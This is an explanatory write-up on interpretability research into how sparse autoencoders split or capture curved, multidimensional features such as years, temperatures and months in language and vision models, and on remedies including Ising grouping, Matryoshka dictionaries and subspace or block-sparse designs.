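The experiments to find when each pattern occurs used artificial activation vectors built from known manifolds. The manifolds had eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), with six variants of each. Each of the 48 manifolds had its own random orientation in a 128-dimensional space, and every vector was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold. TopK dictionaries of 512 latents were then trained on these vectors, with between 3 and 25 latents active on each input.

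The capture score allows each manifold about as many latents as it has dimensions, and measures how much of the manifold's contribution those latents reconstruct with the activations the SAE gave them. The score peaked when about four latents were active. Unrelated manifolds had to share latents when fewer were active, while many more meant that redundant latents were active at every point and the dictionary moved into dilution.

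The peak at four needs careful interpretation because four active latents cannot provide a full set of axes for four manifolds at once. By my count of the shapes' dimensions, four manifolds occupy 10.5 dimensions on average. The groups stood out most clearly in the latents' joint activity at budgets of about 8 to 16 active latents, closer to what a full set of axes would require.

The test is also probably easier than one on a language model would be. All 48 manifolds together need 126 dimensions, so they could fit in the 128 available with little or no overlap.

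### Years and temperatures in Llama

The researchers next studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents nine quantities, including temperature, age, color, the day of the week and the year. They varied each quantity in a suitable text, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation vectors at layer 19. For five of the quantities, they also moved the activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly, which is good evidence that it uses these curves.

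They trained five types of SAE on the same layer: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the activation vector. The main analysis used only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance.

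For each manifold, the researchers picked latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the largest share of what remained. The reconstruction levelled off only well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions, whereas under capture it should stop improving once the two are equal. This result is an average over all the manifolds and SAE types, so it shows that dilution is common but not which SAE type has the most of it.

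The latents for years look different from the count latents in Haiku. In most of the dictionaries, some latents responded to the last digit of the year, while others carried information about the decade. The year 1987 would activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, which together identify the year.

Haiku's addition circuit has a similar division between last digits and rough size. But the interventions on years moved the activation along the whole curve, so they don't show whether Llama processes the two parts separately.

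Labels can hide the connection between members of a group. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the same team, describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperature curve, labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels may be accurate, but a reader who saw them separately would have no reason to suspect that the latents belong to a single scale.

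Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but when the researchers looked only at inputs from one manifold, the latents' activities arranged those inputs in much the same way in every SAE. The SAEs seem to represent the same curve but divide it differently among their latents. The result supports the earlier finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents can still occupy a reproducible subspace.

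### Why steering with one latent can leave the curve

Researchers often steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. If the latent covers one part of a curve, this moves the vector in a straight line and off the curve.

Suppose a quantity lies on the unit circle, its current value is at (1, 0), and a latent's decoder direction is (0, 1). Adding an amount a of that direction gives (1, a). Turning the vector 45 degrees, halfway to the latent's direction, requires a = 1 and increases its length to 1.41. Turning it 80 degrees requires a = 5.7 and increases its length to 5.8, although the model only represents this quantity with vectors of length 1. The model's own rescaling of activation vectors wouldn't fix this, because it would shrink every other feature too.

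Switching a latent off doesn't have a clean effect either. In the idealized pair from Haiku, latents A and B each have an activity of 0.71 at a count of 50. Removing B leaves A's direction, which represents a count of 45, at a strength of 0.71. Someone who expected the removal to delete the count would misread the result.

Small steps between neighboring averages avoid most of this. With ten averages around a circle, the straight path from one to the next stays at least 95% of the radius away from the center. The Llama interventions on whole curves used steps like these.

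Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains why steering with single latents is often weak or unreliable. The argument is sound for a curved feature, but they did not steer with single latents on the same tasks, so it is still unclear how much of the problem the geometry explains.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

An obvious way to find the pieces of one feature is to cluster latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and found groups in which the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles. This was early evidence that several latents can belong to one multidimensional feature.

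Grouping features by cosine similarity works well for the days of the week if their directions share a component. Suppose each day's direction combines a shared "weekday" part of length 2 with a position on a circle of radius 1. The similarity is then 0.92 between neighboring days and 0.62 between the days furthest apart. Without the shared part, the similarity between the days furthest apart drops to −0.90.

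Dalili and Mahdavi used a looser clustering method on the Mistral-7B dictionary that Engels and colleagues had published. They linked any two latents with a similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster, so a chain of neighbors can place latents from opposite sides of a circle in the same cluster. Among clusters with more than three latents, the typical cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance. In a GPT-2 dictionary, which they clustered by another method, the ratio was 2.18.

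Similarity fails in two situations. Under capture, the latents are axes and may be perpendicular. Under tiling, latents for distant stretches of a curve may have little in common, and the chain between them can have gaps. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by their activity, using a model from physics that describes how neighboring magnets influence one another. In this Ising model, each latent i has a value sᵢ of +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

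p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the tie between two latents when all the others stay fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.25, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by e, or about 2.7. If it is −0.25, the odds fall by the same factor. If it is zero, latent j makes no direct difference.

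The couplings are more informative than ordinary correlations because they separate direct links between latents from indirect ones. If latents for snow and skis are both often active alongside a latent for winter, snow and skis will be correlated. In the Ising model, their couplings to winter can account for this correlation, so the coupling between snow and skis can be zero.

The signs of the couplings also indicate how the dictionary covers a manifold. The average sign over all pairs in a group is close to +1 under capture, where all the latents are active together, and close to −1 under shattering, where they exclude one another. Under dilution, positive and negative couplings partly cancel. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of choice. If ten latents lie in a row and only direct neighbors have positive couplings, 9 of the 45 pairs are positive, the rest are negative,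 and the average is −0.6. Haiku's count latents might look roughly like this, which would put them between shattering and dilution.

To find groups, the researchers fit the couplings to the recorded activity, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. They ignore the couplings' signs, since both attraction and exclusion can indicate a shared manifold. They use a standard algorithm to divide the latents into tightly connected communities, then check whether a few dimensions account for most of the variation within each community.

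One study compared five measures of relatedness on nine Llama latents, three each for colors, days and temperature. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor ordinary correlation separated the three groups. Ising couplings did, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. This small test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

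On a full BatchTopK dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias without any labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the amount of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The steering experiments covered only known quantities, so there is no comparable evidence that Llama uses this newly found one.

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround. Many latents respond to several things at once, which blurs the pattern of joint activity, and regrouping can only be as good as the tiling it starts from. Capture and shattering should both produce well-defined communities, but dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, does not.

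In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) provide an outside test of regrouping in general. They built artificial data from 128 known features, half straight and half curved, and measured how much of each feature's variance a single unit or group could reconstruct.

| What they matched to each feature | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
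| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Regrouping helped considerably, but the methods were prone to merging features that tended to occur together. Partial correlation, which discounts indirect associations much as the Ising model does, performed better in such cases. The same researchers had earlier tried to regroup the latents of SAEs for vision models, including with Ising-style couplings, and reported little success.

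### Nested dictionaries for categories

Another approach is to change the SAE so that it produces fewer fragments in the first place. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed one for categories that split or develop gaps. Their dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five levels. The main loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

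loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

In the earlier example, the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and each has strength 1. If the inner dictionary contains only the general latent, and that latent is active on "short", the inner reconstruction lacks only the part specific to the word, and its squared error is 1. If the general latent is inactive because the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, the inner error rises to 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the vector exactly in both cases, so the reconstruction loss of an ordinary SAE does not favor keeping the general latent active.

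The difference appears in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female names still responded to both.

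On Gemma, with 40 active latents, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It also did better in tests that removed one concept while leaving others intact. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Its inner levels are also prone to hedging.

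The advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries may not carry over to every model. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained several designs on GPT-2, with 24,576 latents and 120 of them active, Matryoshka dictionaries had more first-letter absorption than TopK or BatchTopK, although they did better than both on average for concept families such as weekdays and countries. The two studies differ in model, layer, dictionary size and sparsity, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. The nested loss can protect a general latent only if an inner level has learned it, and in GPT-2, first-letter latents may not have reduced the loss enough for an inner level to learn them.

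Nesting also leaves some redundancy and instability. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by training a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times. After each run, the method keeps the innermost latents with the largest estimated effect on the model's next-token loss, and the next run starts with their encoder directions fixed. The selections after the last two runs shared only 197 latents.

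The nested loss doesn't help with a curve, because each latent still has a single direction. The levels can only tile the curve, coarsely at inner levels and more finely at outer ones. The Llama test that found dilution included Matryoshka dictionaries.

### Giving each unit a whole subspace

For curved quantities, a unit with several directions is the more direct remedy. One could instead make each latent a landmark on the manifold and reconstruct a vector as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. This works for a single curve, but activation vectors are sums of several features, so each landmark would stand for a combination, such as Tuesday together with 30 degrees. Covering 7 days and 10 temperatures would take 70 landmarks. Bhalla and colleagues proved that such landmarks generally lie well away from the separate manifolds, so they can't describe each feature by itself.

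Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, that keeps the features separate. It divides the dictionary into groups of, say, six directions. For each input, the encoder computes six numbers per group, and the SAE keeps the groups whose numbers form the longest vectors. Within an active group, all the numbers can vary freely and be negative. Sparsity therefore limits how many groups are active but not how many directions a group uses, which removes the reason for splitting that the covering theorem describes.

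A second term in the loss discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need:

loss = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

Here Eₖ and Dₖ are the encoder and decoder of group k, and ‖·‖∗ adds up how strongly their combined map passes each dimension through. A single group that reconstructs a circle passes two dimensions at nearly full strength, so its penalty is about 2λ. If two groups each handle half the circle, both still need two dimensions, so the total penalty is about 4λ. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that for one feature spread evenly over a sphere, with a small enough λ, the best solution always uses a single group. They have not extended the proof to inputs with several features.

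They also used artificial data to test how splitting depends on the sparsity budget. Each input combined four features of up to 16 dimensions. When a TopK dictionary went from 64 active latents to 32, the number of latents accounting for most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and the reconstruction worsened, explaining only 47% of that feature's variance. The number of latents for four-dimensional features hardly changed. SASA used one or two groups for the 16-dimensional features.

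The months of the year in Mistral-7B are the clearest example from a language model. In an ordinary SAE, 77 latents responded selectively to month names, compared with eight groups in a SASA dictionary. Within the strongest group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

The comparison makes the new design look somewhat better than it is. Each group had eight directions, so the eight groups contained 64 directions, compared with 77 for the SAE. The SAE also had twice as many directions in total and more than three times as many active on each input. The new design mainly improved how the directions were organized. The two groups that contributed most to the ring accounted for 67% of the selected groups' activity on month names, while the 12 corresponding latents accounted for only 28%.

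The GPT-2 comparison is fairer, because all the dictionaries had the same number of directions, training data and sparsity.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters fully absorbed | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Model's prediction quality preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
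| Accuracy of descriptions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA roughly halved absorption for concept families. Part of this advantage could come from the scoring, which compared whole groups of six directions in SASA with single latents in the other dictionaries. SASA still did much better on the first-letter test, which scored single directions in every dictionary, but with only 60 active directions, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption on that test.

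Another test limited every design to at most six directions. The researchers chose units that detect a family, such as weekdays, and used them to predict which weekday the text mentioned. SASA reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best alternative. This matters for curves because it means a group encodes a quantity's value as well as its presence.

Reconstruction was worse, at 98.7% against 99.7%, which makes the shortfall about four times as large. The descriptions were also less accurate, perhaps because a group covers more than a short label can express. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. Such a group avoids splitting the months, but it merges them with other quantities.

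Interventions show that the groups affect the model's output. Removing the subspace of the main month group from Mistral's activation reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, whereas removing a random subspace made no difference. Adding the group's average vector for months, at double strength, raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7% in sentences that had not mentioned a month. However, averaging over months should cancel most of the position on the circle, so the second experiment mainly tests the general idea of a month rather than the circle.

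### Blocks can split too

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces a closely related design for vision models, the block-sparse featurizer, which also selects a few groups of directions by the length of their activity vectors. On artificial sums of manifolds, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching feature, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

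In real vision models, the blocks revealed continuous structure behind units that researchers had studied separately. Inception-v1 has well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found that these neurons all read from a single curved manifold. In a newer model, DINOv3, they found manifolds for shadows and lighting. Blocks also described the activations more concisely than single directions did. The concepts recovered by the blocks typically had two to four dimensions.

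Jerpelea and Ananthram tested one version of this design on their own artificial data and got a lower score, 0.77. This was still higher than the score for the regrouped SAE latents, and it didn't fall when features were correlated. But some curved features split between blocks, almost always between exactly two. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when there was one for each feature. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse.

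This splitting differs from tiling, in which each block covers a separate stretch of the curve. Here the two blocks captured nearly perpendicular parts of the space the curve occupies, somewhat as if one recorded a helix's circular motion and the other its height. Both blocks began to learn the same feature early in training, then diverged until each covered variation that the other missed. The researchers say they don't fully understand why this happens, given that the limit on active blocks should discourage using two for one feature.

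When two blocks share enough of their directions, the proposed remedy allows only the stronger one to be active on a given input. If the overlap grows further, the block that has been stronger more often keeps the feature permanently. On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Real models remain harder, since most features were still spread over several blocks when the blocks were trained on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, and an effect appeared only when quite a few blocks were removed at once. The coordinates within a block also need interpretation. Whether a block is active depends only on the length of its activity vector, so rotating the block's axes doesn't change the reconstruction, and an individual axis may not mean anything.

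A fixed block size also causes the opposite problem, with up to three unrelated straight features sharing one three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore tried dictionaries with blocks of one, two and three dimensions. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but none of their four training methods found it. Once a feature had settled in a block, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.
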